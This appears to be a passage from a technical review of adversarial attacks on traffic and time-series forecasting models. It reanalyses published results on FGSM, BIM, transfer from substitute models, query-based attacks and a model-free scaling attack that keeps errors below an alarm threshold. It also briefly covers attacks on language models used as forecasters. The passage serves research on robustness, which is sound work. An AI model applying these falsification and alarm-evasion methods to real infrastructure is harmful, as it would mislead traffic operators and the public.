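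The researchers chose to run 30,000 iterations, and a weaker attack might need far fewer. The 9,157 queries that trained a substitute in 2021 would be enough for about 4,600 iterations on one window. Newer methods are also designed to get more from each query. *TSFAdv*, an attack on long-range time-series forecasters, also estimates gradients from random shifts, but concentrates the shifts on the frequencies that the forecasts are most sensitive to.

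### Imitating the attack

Another way to save queries is to train a network on the results of an attack, so that it imitates the attacker's choices rather than the target's forecasts. Tarasov and Laponina did this in *Improving the Efficiency of Adversarial Attacks on the TGC-LSTM Traffic Prediction Model* against TGC-LSTM, a recurrent forecaster that combines readings along the road graph.

The first attack, 1VITA, changes a single value in the input window. Each candidate change consists of a time step, a sensor and a size. The attack searches by differential evolution, which starts from random candidates, mutates and recombines them, and keeps those that do more harm. Testing each new candidate takes a query. On 50 test windows, the search took an average of 314 queries per window and raised the RMSE only from 4.20 to 4.23.

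Tarasov and Laponina then trained a small convolutional network on the perturbations the search had found. For any window, this network outputs two maps with one entry per reading. One map estimates how sensitive the forecast is to each reading, and the other estimates how much to change that reading. An attack guided by these maps took an average of 15 queries and 0.1 seconds per window, compared with 2.7 seconds for the search, and raised the RMSE to 17.08.

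The search could change only one value, while the faster attack used what Tarasov and Laponina describe as a richer perturbation, so the larger error does not show that the network is better than the search at choosing readings. The average of 15 queries leaves out those used to collect the training examples. If the attacker collected 100 examples at 314 queries each, the total would be 31,400, more than three times what Poudel and Li's substitute needed.

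The method builds on a learning-based attack from *Learn from Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper's main tests used 100 examples, on series such as electricity consumption, temperatures and exchange rates. Once trained, the network needs no further queries, but its attacks were often weaker than those of 1VITA, the search it imitated. In one test on electricity data, the network raised the error measure from 0.59 to 0.71, while 1VITA raised it to 0.92. On two of the four datasets, the network picked the same point as 1VITA in at most 20% of cases. Xiao and colleagues also report that predicting several sensitive points at once remains difficult.

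## What the 2021 experiment found and how to read its percentages

Poudel and Li ran each of the four target models twice on the same 2,616 windows, first with the real readings and then with falsified ones. They compared both sets of forecasts with the traffic that followed and reported the RMSE over all windows, all 150 sensors and all 12 forecast hours.

The experiment used two methods to falsify the windows, both limited to changing each reading by at most 0.2 standard deviations. FGSM shifts every reading by the full 0.2 in one step. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) takes ten steps of 0.05, recomputes the substitute's gradients before each one, and brings any reading that has moved more than 0.2 back to that limit. The errors below are in vehicles per hour.

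| Target model | RMSE before | After FGSM | Rise | After BIM | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCGRNN | 529.88 | 669.87 | 26.41% | 607.14 | 14.58% |
| DCRNN | 770.04 | 1,186.41 | 54.07% | 1,013.66 | 31.63% |
| Linear regression | 1,870.43 | 1,916.83 | 2.48% | 1,891.21 | 1.11% |
| Historical average | 935.46 | 935.46 | 0 | 935.46 | 0 |

The paper's text gives 699.87 for GCGRNN after FGSM and 770.4 for DCRNN before the attack. Both look like misprints, because only the table's values produce the reported percentages.

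Poudel and Li write in their abstract that the attack can degrade a model's "prediction accuracy up to 54%". The 54% is the increase in DCRNN's RMSE, not a loss of half its accuracy. They conclude that GCGRNN is more robust than DCRNN, and that the two traditional models are more robust than either. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second depends largely on how they express the damage.

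### How far the readings and forecasts moved

The same table has columns labeled "L2" that show how far each attack moved the readings and the forecasts. L2 usually means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. FGSM's entry for the readings is 3.35 × 10⁸. If that were a distance over 1,800 readings, the typical reading would have moved by about 8 million vehicles an hour, but the busiest sensors record little more than 10,000.

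The entries make sense as squared distances. Dividing 3.35 × 10⁸ by 1,800 gives about 186,000, whose square root is 431 vehicles an hour. This equals 0.2 standard deviations if the standard deviation is about 2,160. Poudel and Li do not convert their distances this way, so the typical movements below are calculated from their table.

| Target model | Readings, FGSM | Forecasts, FGSM | Readings, BIM | Forecasts, BIM |
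|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCGRNN | 431 | 426 | 305 | 316 |
| DCRNN | 431 | 986 | 284 | 749 |
| Linear regression | 431 | 419 | 284 | 277 |

BIM harmed all three models less than FGSM did, even though it recalculates the direction of its changes at each step, mainly because it changed the readings less. The squared distance between the original and altered readings was half as large as with FGSM for GCGRNN and 43% as large for the other two models.

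BIM can leave much of its budget unused. If a reading's gradient keeps the same sign, the reading reaches the limit after four steps and stays there, but if the sign keeps changing, the reading moves up and down by 0.05 and can finish close to where it started. FGSM takes only one step, so it uses the whole budget on every reading.

BIM was slightly more effective relative to how far it moved the readings. The squared change in DCRNN's forecasts was 5.2 times the squared change in its readings under FGSM and 7.0 times under BIM. For GCGRNN the ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.08, and for linear regression it hardly changed. Because FGSM disturbed the readings more than BIM did, the experiment does not show that FGSM's one step is better than BIM's ten. For a fair comparison, the researchers could have raised BIM's budget until both methods moved the readings equally far.

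### Dividing by the error before or after the attack

Poudel and Li define degradation as the rise in error divided by the error before the attack:

(RMSE_after − RMSE_before) / RMSE_before

For DCRNN, the increase in error relative to the error before the attack is (1,186.41 − 770.04) / 770.04, or 54.07%. Liu and colleagues divide by the error after the attack instead, which gives 416.37 / 1,186.41, or 35.1%, for the same result.

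If d is the degradation by the first formula, the second gives d / (1 + d). The two are close when d is small, so linear regression's 2.48% becomes 2.42%. But if the error grows tenfold, the first formula gives 900% and the second gives 90%. The second formula always gives less than 100%, however large the error.

This makes figures from different papers hard to compare. Liu and colleagues report 67.8% for an MAE that rose from 1.975 to 6.1329, a 210.5% rise by the 2021 formula. A reader comparing 67.8% with 54% would think the two attacks were about equally strong. Even after conversion, the figures are not fully comparable, because they come from different models, data, budgets and error measures.

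The percentage also depends on the error measure. DCRNN's RMSE rose by 54%, but its mean squared error, which is the RMSE squared, rose by 137%.

Dividing by the error before the attack also makes a model that was inaccurate to begin with look robust. In Zhang's 2026 tests, an attack on a five-sensor corridor in Los Angeles raised DCRNN's error there from 3.8 to 26.4 miles an hour. It raised the error of STGCN, a graph-based forecaster that uses convolutions instead of a recurrent network, from 5.9 to 27.0. The two models ended up almost equally wrong, yet DCRNN's error rose by 595% and STGCN's by 358%. For this reason, Zhang uses absolute errors to compare defences.

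### Splitting the attacked error into three parts

How much a shifted forecast adds to the error depends on the error that was already there. Let e be the error of a forecast before the attack and s the amount by which the attack shifts the forecast. The new error is e + s, and its square is

(e + s)² = e² + s² + 2es

If a model forecasts 4,600 vehicles for an hour in which 5,000 pass, e is −400. If the attack lowers the forecast by 300, the error becomes −700 and its square is 160,000 + 90,000 + 240,000 = 490,000. If the attack raises the forecast by 300, the error becomes −100 and its square is 160,000 + 90,000 − 240,000 = 10,000. The last term in each sum, the cross-term, is positive when the attack pushes a forecast further in the direction it was already wrong.

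Averaged over all forecasts, the new squared error is the old squared error plus the squared shift plus the cross-term. Poudel and Li do not split the error this way, but their table gives the other three values, so the cross-term can be found by subtraction. The figures below are in thousands, with small differences due to rounding.

| Target model and attack | Old squared error | Squared shift | Cross-term | New squared error |
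|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCGRNN, FGSM | 280.8 | 181.7 | −13.7 | 448.7 |
| GCGRNN, BIM | 280.8 | 100.0 | −12.2 | 368.6 |
| DCRNN, FGSM | 593.0 | 972.2 | −157.6 | 1,407.6 |
| DCRNN, BIM | 593.0 | 561.1 | −126.6 | 1,027.5 |
| Linear regression, FGSM | 3,498.5 | 175.6 | 0.2 | 3,674.2 |
| Linear regression, BIM | 3,498.5 | 76.7 | 1.5 | 3,576.7 |

The row for linear regression under FGSM also supports reading the "L2" columns as squared distances. The rise in squared error calculated from the RMSE columns is 175,729, and the squared shift calculated from the distance column is 175,556. These figures differ by less than 0.1%, which would be unlikely if the distances meant something else.

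The cross-term is close to zero for linear regression, slightly negative for GCGRNN and clearly negative for DCRNN. The attack changed the forecasts a lot but did not push them further in the direction of their existing errors. For DCRNN, it corrected those errors slightly more often than it worsened them.

An attacker who knew both the model and the true traffic could do much better. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, derive the exact worst case for a linear model. If the attacker can change each input by at most δ, and W is the sum of the absolute values of the model's weights, the largest possible squared error is

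(|e| + δW)² = e² + (δW)² + 2|e|δW

Here the cross-term is never negative. With an existing error of 400, a budget of 100 and W = 1.5, the attacker can raise the error to 550.

The 2021 table can also be used to calculate the largest RMSE that shifts of the observed size could have produced, which is the old RMSE plus the typical shift. If FGSM had made every shift proportional to the existing error and in the same direction, GCGRNN's RMSE would have reached 956, a rise of 80%. DCRNN's would have risen by 128% and linear regression's by 22%.

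The missing alignment may be due to the value that the attack treated as correct, which FGSM uses to determine which direction is harmful. Poudel and Li call this value "the target" and do not specify whether it was the true traffic or the target model's forecast. If they used the forecast, the substitute's error would be only its error in copying the target model, which has no particular connection with the target model's errors against real traffic. If they used the true traffic, the substitute apparently did not share enough of the target model's errors for the true values to help the attack.

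Either way, the reported damage does not seem to depend on knowing future traffic. A real attacker would not know it, so the experiment does not overstate the threat in this respect.

### Are the simple models more robust?

FGSM moved linear regression's forecasts by 419 vehicles an hour and GCGRNN's by 426. The table gives these as squared distances, 3.16 and 3.27. Linear regression was almost as sensitive to the false readings as GCGRNN. Linear regression's percentage is small because its error was already 1,870 vehicles an hour, and moving the forecasts another 419 in a direction unrelated to that error adds little to it.

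Poudel and Li notice that the two models' forecasts moved by similar amounts, and suggest that the traditional models' low accuracy may have contributed to their robustness. The error split shows how large that contribution is. With a cross-term of zero, the new RMSE is √(e² + s²), so the same shift gives different percentages for regressions of different accuracy:

| RMSE before attack | Typical shift | RMSE after attack | Rise |
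|---|---|---|---|
| 1,870 (the 2021 attack study) | 419 | 1,917 | 2.5% |
| 1,087 (the GCGRNN study) | 419 | 1,165 | 7.2% |
| 530 (a regression as accurate as GCGRNN) | 419 | 675 | 27.5% |

The last two rows are hypothetical, because a better-fitted regression would have different weights and might shift by a different amount. But they show that a linear model with GCGRNN's accuracy and the observed shift would have looked no more robust than GCGRNN.

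The regression in the attack study was also unusually weak. Its RMSE of 1,870 was not much better than the roughly 2,160, about one standard deviation, that would result from forecasting the network's average flow for every sensor and hour. Poudel and Li attributed the high error to the assumption of linearity, but Lin and colleagues' regression made the same assumption on the same sensors and had an RMSE of 1,087, so something other than linearity probably contributed to the error.

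A fairer test of simple models would include vector autoregression, which Lin and colleagues also ran. It is linear too, but it forecasts each sensor from the readings of all 150 sensors, and its RMSE was 890, lower than that of either traditional model in the attack study. It would also give an attacker more inputs to alter, since each forecast from 12 hours of data would depend on 1,800 readings, compared with 12 for the ordinary regression.

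Ribeiro and Schön show how extra inputs can make a linear model more vulnerable to attack. In one of their constructions, every input carries a little information about the outcome. As the number of inputs grows, the ordinary error falls towards zero while the error under attack grows without limit, because the sum of the absolute weights keeps rising. Each input gets smaller as more are added, but the attacker's budget stays the same. Traffic readings do not shrink when a city installs more sensors, so the error under attack need not grow as sharply there. The result is still a good reason not to assume that linearity protects a model.

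The models rank differently by their error after the attack than by the percentages. Under FGSM, GCGRNN had an RMSE of 670, still lower than the historical average (935) and linear regression (1,870) had without any attack. An operator who expected exactly this attack would do better to keep GCGRNN than to switch to either simple model. An attack would have to raise GCGRNN's RMSE by more than 77% from its level without an attack to make it worse than the historical average.

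A much smaller rise in RMSE, 21%, was enough to make DCRNN worse than the historical average, whose RMSE was 935. Both attacks raised DCRNN's RMSE above that level, to 1,186 under FGSM and 1,014 under BIM. These figures assume that the attacker falsifies every window. If the attacker falsified only some windows with FGSM, DCRNN's RMSE over the whole period would stay below 935 until the share of falsified windows reached about 35%.

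The historical average is immune to the attack, but for the same reason it cannot respond to a crash or a closed lane. It was more accurate here than in the GCGRNN study, where its RMSE was 1,087. This may be because Poudel and Li averaged the same weekday over several weeks, while Lin and colleagues averaged the same hours across different days.

Whichever formula is used, the same change in readings moved DCRNN's forecasts more than twice as far as GCGRNN's, or more than five times as far in squared distance. Zhang also found DCRNN to be the most vulnerable of five graph-based forecasters on two of three datasets when he limited the change to each reading. On speed data from the San Francisco Bay Area, DCRNN's error on the attacked corridor rose from 2.0 to 29.0 miles an hour, while no other model's exceeded 8.2. The ranking changed when Zhang shaped the false readings to look like real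 congestion. An attention-based model called STAGGCN then had a larger error than DCRNN on all three datasets.

Research on sensor failures gives some support to the idea that more accurate models are more fragile. In *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures*, Hamad, Mutahir and colleagues (2026) tested forecasting models trained on complete data by setting the readings of randomly chosen sensors to zero, varying the share of failed sensors from none to all. The models that were most accurate with complete data often degraded most sharply, while less accurate ones were steadier.

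Part of that pattern could arise because measuring each model against its own baseline makes models with high baseline errors look better. To guard against this, Hamad and colleagues also set a fixed limit of 10% error, based on what traffic managers need, and find how many failed sensors push a model past it. Sensor failures also differ from attacks because no one chooses the false readings to mislead the model, though the readings can be further from normal. In the Los Angeles data, a reading of zero is about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, more than nine times the 2021 experiment's budget.

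### The unexplained row for the historical average

FGSM's squared distance for the readings is the same, 3.35 × 10⁸, for GCGRNN, DCRNN and linear regression, as expected, because FGSM uses its full budget whatever the gradients are. For the historical average, the table lists 132 × 10⁸ under FGSM and 129 × 10⁸ under BIM. These distances correspond to typical changes of about 2,700 vehicles an hour, more than six times what a budget of 0.2 allows.

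Poudel and Li suggest that FGSM and BIM made large changes because the substitute failed to imitate the historical average, but this does not explain the figures. A poor substitute can make FGSM change a reading in the wrong direction but not by a larger amount, and BIM clips its result to the same limit. Either the researchers used different settings for the historical average or the entries measure something else.

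The calculation may have paired each falsified window with the wrong original, in which case it would mostly measure ordinary differences between times of day. Two unrelated readings in these data typically differ by √2 standard deviations, or about 3,050 vehicles an hour, and readings from the same sensor would differ by less. The table's 2,700 is consistent with this. A mix-up would also explain why FGSM and BIM have almost the same distance in this row, when FGSM's is at least twice BIM's in every other row. Only the original code or data could confirm this guess.

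The anomaly has no effect on the historical average's RMSE, which does not depend on the current readings.

### The missing comparison with random noise

Poudel and Li report no test with random changes of the same size as FGSM's. FGSM moved every reading by about 431 vehicles an hour, and a change that large might do harm whatever its direction. The 54% therefore combines the effect of using the substitute's gradients with the effect any change of that size would have had.

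With little extra compute, the researchers could have randomly raised or lowered each of the 1,800 readings in a window by 0.2 standard deviations and fed the result to the target model, but they did not run this test. If DCRNN's RMSE had again risen to about 1,186, the queries, the substitute and the gradients would have added nothing. If it had risen only to 800, almost all the damage would have come from the gradients.

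Suppose a linear model forecasts traffic by averaging a sensor's past 12 readings. An attacker who raises all 12 by 431 raises the forecast by 431. If random noise instead moves each reading up or down by 431, the changes largely cancel, and the forecast typically moves by 431/√12, or about 125. The attack's squared shift is therefore 12 times that of the noise.

If the forecast depends only on the latest reading, with a weight of 1, a random change moves it by 431 up or down, as far as the attack does. Noise is therefore nearly as harmful as an attack when a model relies on a few readings, and much less harmful when the model spreads its weight over many. DCRNN and GCGRNN combine readings from many sensors, which suggests that noise would have done less harm than FGSM, but the table doesn't show how much less.

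Another useful control would raise all 1,800 readings by the budget, or lower them all, which requires no queries and no substitute. Sensor readings across a city tend to rise and fall together, so a forecaster learns to respond to a general increase. GCGRNN's forecasts moved 99% as far as the readings did, and linear regression's moved 97% as far, which is consistent with such a simple shift. FGSM may have done little more to these two models than raise or lower the whole network's traffic. Only DCRNN's forecasts moved much further than its readings.

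Later traffic studies include random comparisons, but most of these test something different. Liu and colleagues and Zhang both attack randomly chosen sensors but still use gradients to decide how to change the readings, so their comparisons show how much the choice of sensors matters. It mattered little in Zhang's tests, where choosing sensors at random produced a larger error than choosing them by gradient in three of four cases.

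*PEANUT* (2026) tests an attack that alters the road graph instead of the readings, using STGCN on three California datasets. The attack did more harm than random alterations but did not always beat simple rules for choosing what to alter. One such rule, based on how many connections each sensor has, needs only a map and worked exceptionally well on all three datasets.

Lin, Lai and colleagues (2025), a separate group from the one behind GCGRNN, tested forecasters under Gaussian noise and, separately, under adversarial attacks in *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting*. They did not compare noise and attacks of equal size.

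The most direct evidence comes from Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*. They are a different team from the one behind the 2022 traffic attacks. They attacked eight forecasters using only queries, without a substitute. Like SPSA, their method estimates a gradient from the model's response to small random changes, but the goal is to push the forecast towards a random series. The method then changes each reading by a fixed amount in the estimated direction. For comparison, they also tested Gaussian noise of the same intensity.

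One of the five datasets records hourly road traffic in Istanbul. Four of the models are general language models that forecast by continuing a sequence of numbers. Time-LLM is a language model adapted to time series, TimeGPT was trained only on time series, and iTransformer and TimesNet are conventional forecasters trained on this dataset. The table gives each model's mean absolute error (MAE) on the Istanbul data, and the last column is calculated from the other columns.

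| Model | MAE, real readings | With noise | With attack | Share of the attack's harm that noise matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.844 | 0.908 | 1.073 | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 0.779 | 0.864 | 1.214 | 20% |
| LLaMa 2 | 1.005 | 1.063 | 1.083 | 74% |
| Mistral | 0.973 | 1.031 | 1.217 | 24% |
| Time-LLM | 1.013 | 1.221 | 1.328 | 66% |
| TimeGPT | 1.201 | 1.204 | 1.218 | 18% |
| iTransformer | 0.995 | 1.015 | 1.034 | 51% |
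| TimesNet | 1.022 | 1.035 | 1.047 | 52% |

By this measure, the attack harmed every model more than noise did. Noise did a fifth as much damage as the attack to GPT-4, and about half as much to iTransformer and TimesNet, the two models most like the 2021 targets. But by mean squared error, noise harmed iTransformer slightly more than the attack did (1.103 against 1.097).

These proportions do not carry over directly to Los Angeles, because the 2024 attack had a much smaller budget, 2% of the dataset's mean, and estimated gradients from queries instead of computing them on a substitute. But the range shows how much the missing noise control could matter. FGSM raised DCRNN's RMSE by 416 vehicles an hour. If noise had raised it 18% to 74% as much, as it did in Istanbul, the increase from noise would have been 75 to 308 vehicles an hour.

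## When a perturbation carries over to a different model

FGSM can do more damage than random noise only if the directions that raise the substitute's error also raise the target's. Researchers call this transfer. Because a forecast can be wrong by any amount, transfer between forecasters is a matter of degree. A natural measure is the damage that a perturbation computed on the substitute does to the target, divided by the damage from a perturbation of the same size computed on the target itself.

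### Agreement between gradients

Suppose an attacker wants to raise one forecast, such as the traffic at one sensor an hour ahead. Let w_i be the change in the target's forecast when reading i rises by one vehicle. FGSM on the substitute moves every reading by ε, up or down according to the sign s_i of the substitute's gradient (+1 or −1). For small changes, the target's forecast moves by about

ε · Σ_i w_i s_i

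An attacker with the target's own gradients would get every sign right and move the forecast by ε · Σ_i |w_i|, the most that the budget allows. An attacker using the substitute's gradients moves it by 2p − 1 times this amount, where p is the share of the total sensitivity Σ_i |w_i| that lies on readings where the two models' signs agree. The attack therefore has no effect when the signs agree on exactly half the sensitivity. In the earlier example of f and g, they agree on three quarters of it, so the attacker gets half the maximum effect.

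Slight agreement still helps the attacker when the window is large. If all 1,800 readings matter equally and the signs agree on 55% of them, the transferred attack moves the forecast a tenth as far as an attack on the target itself. Random signs would typically move it only √1,800 / 1,800, or 2.4%, as far, so the transferred attack is still about four times as effective as noise.

The real attack raises the total error over 1,800 forecasts, which adds a difficulty that classifiers do not have. Moving away from the correct label harms both classifiers, but two forecasters can be wrong on opposite sides of the true value, so the same change can harm one and help the other. Suppose the true traffic is 5,000, the substitute forecasts 4,900 and the target forecasts 5,100. The attack lowers the substitute's forecast to increase its error. If the target's forecast also drops by 150, its error shrinks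 from 100 to 50. Only a larger drop does harm. A drop of 300, for example, takes the target's forecast to 4,800 and doubles its error to 200.

The size of the target's gradients matters as well as their direction, and *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* adds a third influence, the shape of the substitute's error surface. A complicated model's error can have many narrow peaks, and a perturbation found by climbing one of them may do nothing to a target without a peak in the same place. In tests on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, simpler substitutes with steadier error surfaces tended to work better. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) similarly found that image classifiers trained to be smooth made the best substitutes, even when another substitute shared the target's training method. By this reasoning, ResNet-50, with its 50 layers, was a questionable substitute for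 the 2021 experiment, and Poudel and Li tried no simpler one.

### Early evidence from classifiers

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured transfer between five kinds of digit classifier: deep networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours. For each kind, they trained five models on separate sets of 10,000 images. Images altered to mislead one logistic regression model also misled the others more than 94% of the time, and the rate for deep networks was at least 49%.

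Transfer varied more between different kinds of model. Depending on the model used to alter the images, deep networks misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of them, and decision trees misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29%. Some of this variation probably arose because the changes made using a decision tree were about a tenth as large as the others.

The researchers then trained a logistic regression on 800 answers from each of two commercial services. Images altered with it fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. These rates are a poor guide to how far a forecast would move, because the study changed pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range or more and counted any change of label as a success.

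### Transfer between traffic forecasters

Liu and colleagues tested transfer on PeMS-BAY, a dataset of speeds from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. Their target was Graph WaveNet, which combines convolutions over time with a road graph that it learns in training. The substitute, STAWNET, uses attention to weigh sensors against one another. Both descend from WaveNet, a convolutional design for generating speech, so the experiment tested transfer between related models. The attack took five steps and could alter a tenth of the sensors by up to half the range of speeds in the data.

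| What the attacker had | MAE before (mph) | MAE after (mph) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet and the true future traffic (white-box) | 2.03 | 6.47 | 219% |
| Graph WaveNet only (grey-box) | 1.98 | 6.13 | 211% |
| STAWNET only (black-box) | 1.98 | 4.56 | 131% |

Liu and colleagues give the white-box and black-box figures as 68.65% and 56.67%, because they divide by the error after the attack.

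The grey-box row is the best baseline for measuring transfer, because the grey-box and black-box tests followed the same procedure on different models. In the white-box test, the attacker also had the true future traffic, and Liu and colleagues retrained the target, which is why the error before the attack differs. Compared with the grey-box attack through Graph WaveNet itself, the attack through STAWNET raised the error by 62% as much.

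The choice of sensors contributed little to this. When Liu and colleagues altered randomly chosen sensors but still took the directions from STAWNET, the MAE rose to 4.24. That increase was 88% as large as the one with carefully chosen sensors.

Their figures can also be used to split the squared error into old error, shift and cross-term. The cross-term accounts for about 5% of the rise in squared error in the black-box test, compared with 12% in the white-box test, where the attacker knew the true traffic. As in the 2021 experiment, nearly all the added error in the black-box test came from the size of the shift. An attack that moves forecasts far enough can therefore increase the error without knowing whether they started above or below the true values.

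These results do not show how much querying the target model helps the attack, because Liu and colleagues do not specify whether STAWNET learned from training data or from the target's outputs.

Zhang varied the architectures much more widely. He used each of five forecasters (Graph WaveNet, STGCN, DCRNN and two attention-based models, STTN and STAGGCN) as a substitute to attack the other four on three datasets. This gave 60 transferred attacks, and he added 15 white-box attacks for comparison. The attacker trained the substitute on public data, without querying the target model, and tried to falsify the forecast for a connected corridor of five sensors.

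Perturbations from every substitute raised the corridor error of every target, but always by less than white-box attacks did. Transferred perturbations did the most damage on PeMS-D4, which records traffic flow rather than speed, and against DCRNN. The white-box results followed the same pattern. On PeMS-D4, a budget-limited attack raised DCRNN's corridor error from 6.2 to 152.7 vehicles per five minutes, and Graph WaveNet's from 6.2 to 28.4. Zhang suggests that sensors in PeMS-D4 have fewer neighbours whose readings could make up for a false one.

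Zhang's matrix is also relevant to the doubt about whether Poudel and Li's substitute copied DCRNN well. If attacks degrade DCRNN most whichever architecture supplies the gradients, DCRNN is probably unusually sensitive to false readings in general, and its 54% rise in error is weak evidence that the substitute copied it well.

Zhang's attacker also did not need readings from every sensor. It estimated the missing readings by choosing values that fit the observed ones and minimised the weighted squared differences between neighbours on the road graph. Attacks computed from these estimates transferred as well as attacks computed from complete readings.

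Zhang also cites the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues as evidence that poisoned training data transfer between forecasting architectures.

### Much weaker transfer between general forecasters

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) report very different results in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*. They attacked four general time-series models: the fully connected FreTS, the recurrent SegRNN, the convolutional TimesNet and the transformer iTransformer. Each model served in turn as a substitute for the other three, and all four were trained on the same recorded data rather than on each other's outputs. One of the three datasets, Traffic, consists of PeMS measurements of road occupancy, the share of time that a vehicle is over a detector. The models forecast 96 steps from the previous 96, and the attacker could change each reading by at most 10% of its value.

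In most of their tests, Su and colleagues required a false reading to stay the same in every window that contains it, whereas Poudel and Li could raise a reading in one window and lower it in the next. To apply this rule to FGSM, Su and colleagues picked one of the conflicting changes at random for each reading, a crude adaptation that weakens the attack.

Their own method, MI-TGAM, is designed to follow the rule. It adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain a reading and moves the reading by the sign of the total. It repeats this for ten steps, and each step keeps some of the direction of the previous ones.

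The table gives the average rise in mean squared error. The last row drops the consistency rule for the older methods and uses only TimesNet as the substitute.

| Dataset | FGSM, white-box | FGSM, transferred | MI-TGAM, white-box | MI-TGAM, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 6.1% | 4.3% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Electricity consumption | 8.0% | 4.4% | 25.7% | 8.0% |
| Traffic | 3.1% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 2.1% |
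| Traffic, without the rule | 85.9% | 0.2% | 15.5% | 0.9% |

BIM's results on Traffic are identical to FGSM's. This would happen if no gradient changed sign during BIM's ten steps, which suggests that the perturbations were small enough for the models to respond almost linearly.

In the last row, FGSM nearly doubled the error of TimesNet, the model it was computed on, but barely affected the other three. MI-TGAM was much weaker against TimesNet but transferred better. It sums gradients over many windows, which probably cancels whatever is peculiar to one model in one window. When Su and colleagues plotted the perturbations from four substitutes, MI-TGAM's followed similar paths, while those of an older iterative method diverged.

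The average of 0.2% is slightly misleading. Every method in that test lowered SegRNN's error by about 3% to 4%, including one based on Bayesian optimisation that hardly affected the other models. This looks more like an inconsistency in SegRNN's baseline than an effect of the attacks. Without SegRNN, transferred FGSM perturbations raise error by 1.8% on average, which is still tiny.

### Why the results differ so much

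Different perturbation budgets account for part of the gap. Liu and colleagues allowed a speed to change by up to half its range, enough to turn free-flowing traffic into a jam, while Su and colleagues allowed changes of up to a tenth of each reading. All three transfer studies varied the budget only for attacks that used the target's own gradients, so they do not show how quickly transfer weakens as the budget shrinks.

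The size of the perturbation budget alone cannot explain the contrast with Poudel and Li. Their typical change of 431 vehicles was about 10% of the average reading in Los Angeles, close to what Su and colleagues allowed. The two budgets differed most where traffic was light, since Poudel and Li's 2021 budget allowed a reading of 1,000 vehicles to change by 43%.

The error before the attack is probably more important here. Occupancy lies between 0 and 1, so the mean squared errors of 0.4 to 0.7 on Traffic make sense only for standardised data. FreTS had an error of 0.564, while GCGRNN's RMSE of 530 in 2021 corresponds to a mean squared error of about 0.06 in standardised units. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations would add 0.04 to either, raising GCGRNN's error by about 65% and that of FreTS by 7%.

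The transferred attacks raised the error by 1.5% for FreTS and 2.0% for iTransformer, which corresponds to forecast shifts of about 0.09 standard deviations if the cross-term was negligible. FGSM moved GCGRNN's forecasts about twice as far in 2021. The transferred attacks on the general forecasters were therefore weaker, but the difference is much smaller than it looks from the percentages.

The effect of an attack also depends on the data, even when the model stays the same. In the grey-box setting, Liu and colleagues' strongest attack on Graph WaveNet raised the MAE by 211% in the Bay Area but by only 25% in Los Angeles. Part of this difference again comes from dividing by the MAE before the attack, which was 6.35 in Los Angeles and 1.98 in the Bay Area. But the absolute rise was also smaller in Los Angeles, at 1.6 miles an hour compared with 4.2.

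Longer input windows may also protect the general forecasters. Su and colleagues found that attacks on SegRNN weakened as the input window grew from 48 to 120 steps, though these were white-box attacks on the transformer data. The traffic studies use input windows of 12 steps.

The consistency rule, by contrast, explains little of the weak transfer. On Traffic, FGSM attacks computed on TimesNet lowered the other models' error by an average of 0.7% with the rule and raised it by an average of only 0.2% without it. Differences in architecture alone don't explain the weak transfer either. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) advise attackers of time-series classifiers to train the substitute on the target's training set, preferably with a similar architecture. Zhang's attacks did harm even between dissimilar architectures, but attacks transferred poorly between the models that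 Su and colleagues tested, although those models had the same training data.

Another difference is that Poudel and Li trained their substitute on the target model's outputs. This may have brought the substitute's gradients closer to the target's, but too many other things also changed in the 2021 experiment to tell.

### An attack without queries or a substitute

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) does without both. It attacks Spacetime, a forecaster that summarises the past in an internal state and updates that state at each step by mostly linear rules. Spacetime forecasts a single series, so there are no neighbouring sensors.

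If an attacker multiplies every reading in the window by 1.1, a nearly linear model's forecast also grows by about 10%. The attacker can exploit this without gradients and only has to decide how much to scale the readings. Anand and Pappas set no fixed limit on how much each reading can change. Their attack aims to keep the size of the forecast error just below a threshold δ, above which an alarm sounds.

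Let Y be the size of the true future series (the square root of the sum of its squared values), F the size of the forecast, and β the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 for a good forecaster. The squared size of the error is then

F² − 2βFY + Y²

The attacker sets this equal to (δ − s)², where s is a safety margin, and solves for F. With β equal to 1, the answer is F = Y ± (δ − s). Since the forecast scales with the input, the attacker multiplies the window by

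1 ± (δ − s) / Y

If Y is 10,000 and δ − s is 1,000, every reading rises or falls by 10%.

Anand and Pappas tested the method on a San Francisco traffic series, among others. Spacetime's MAE on that series was 0.012 on the real readings and 0.069 under projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps, with full access to the model. Under the attack without a model, it was 0.261, almost four times as high as with full access.

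That ranking reflects the alarm's threshold, which was 1 for this series, more than the value of gradients. If the model forecast 12 steps ahead, as in the paper's main test on electricity data, an error of 0.26 at every step has a combined size of 0.9, just under the limit. The same calculation for projected gradient descent gives 0.24, so it stopped far below the limit. How close it gets depends partly on its step size, and in the electricity test the model-free attack did about as much damage as gradient descent with small or moderate steps. A threshold so far above the model's normal error also makes any attack look strong.

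The method's formula uses the true future values, which a real attacker would have to replace with a forecast, perhaps from a model trained on public data. The attacker would also need to know the alarm threshold or guess it cautiously. A few queries could help estimate β, but Anand and Pappas treat these queries as optional.

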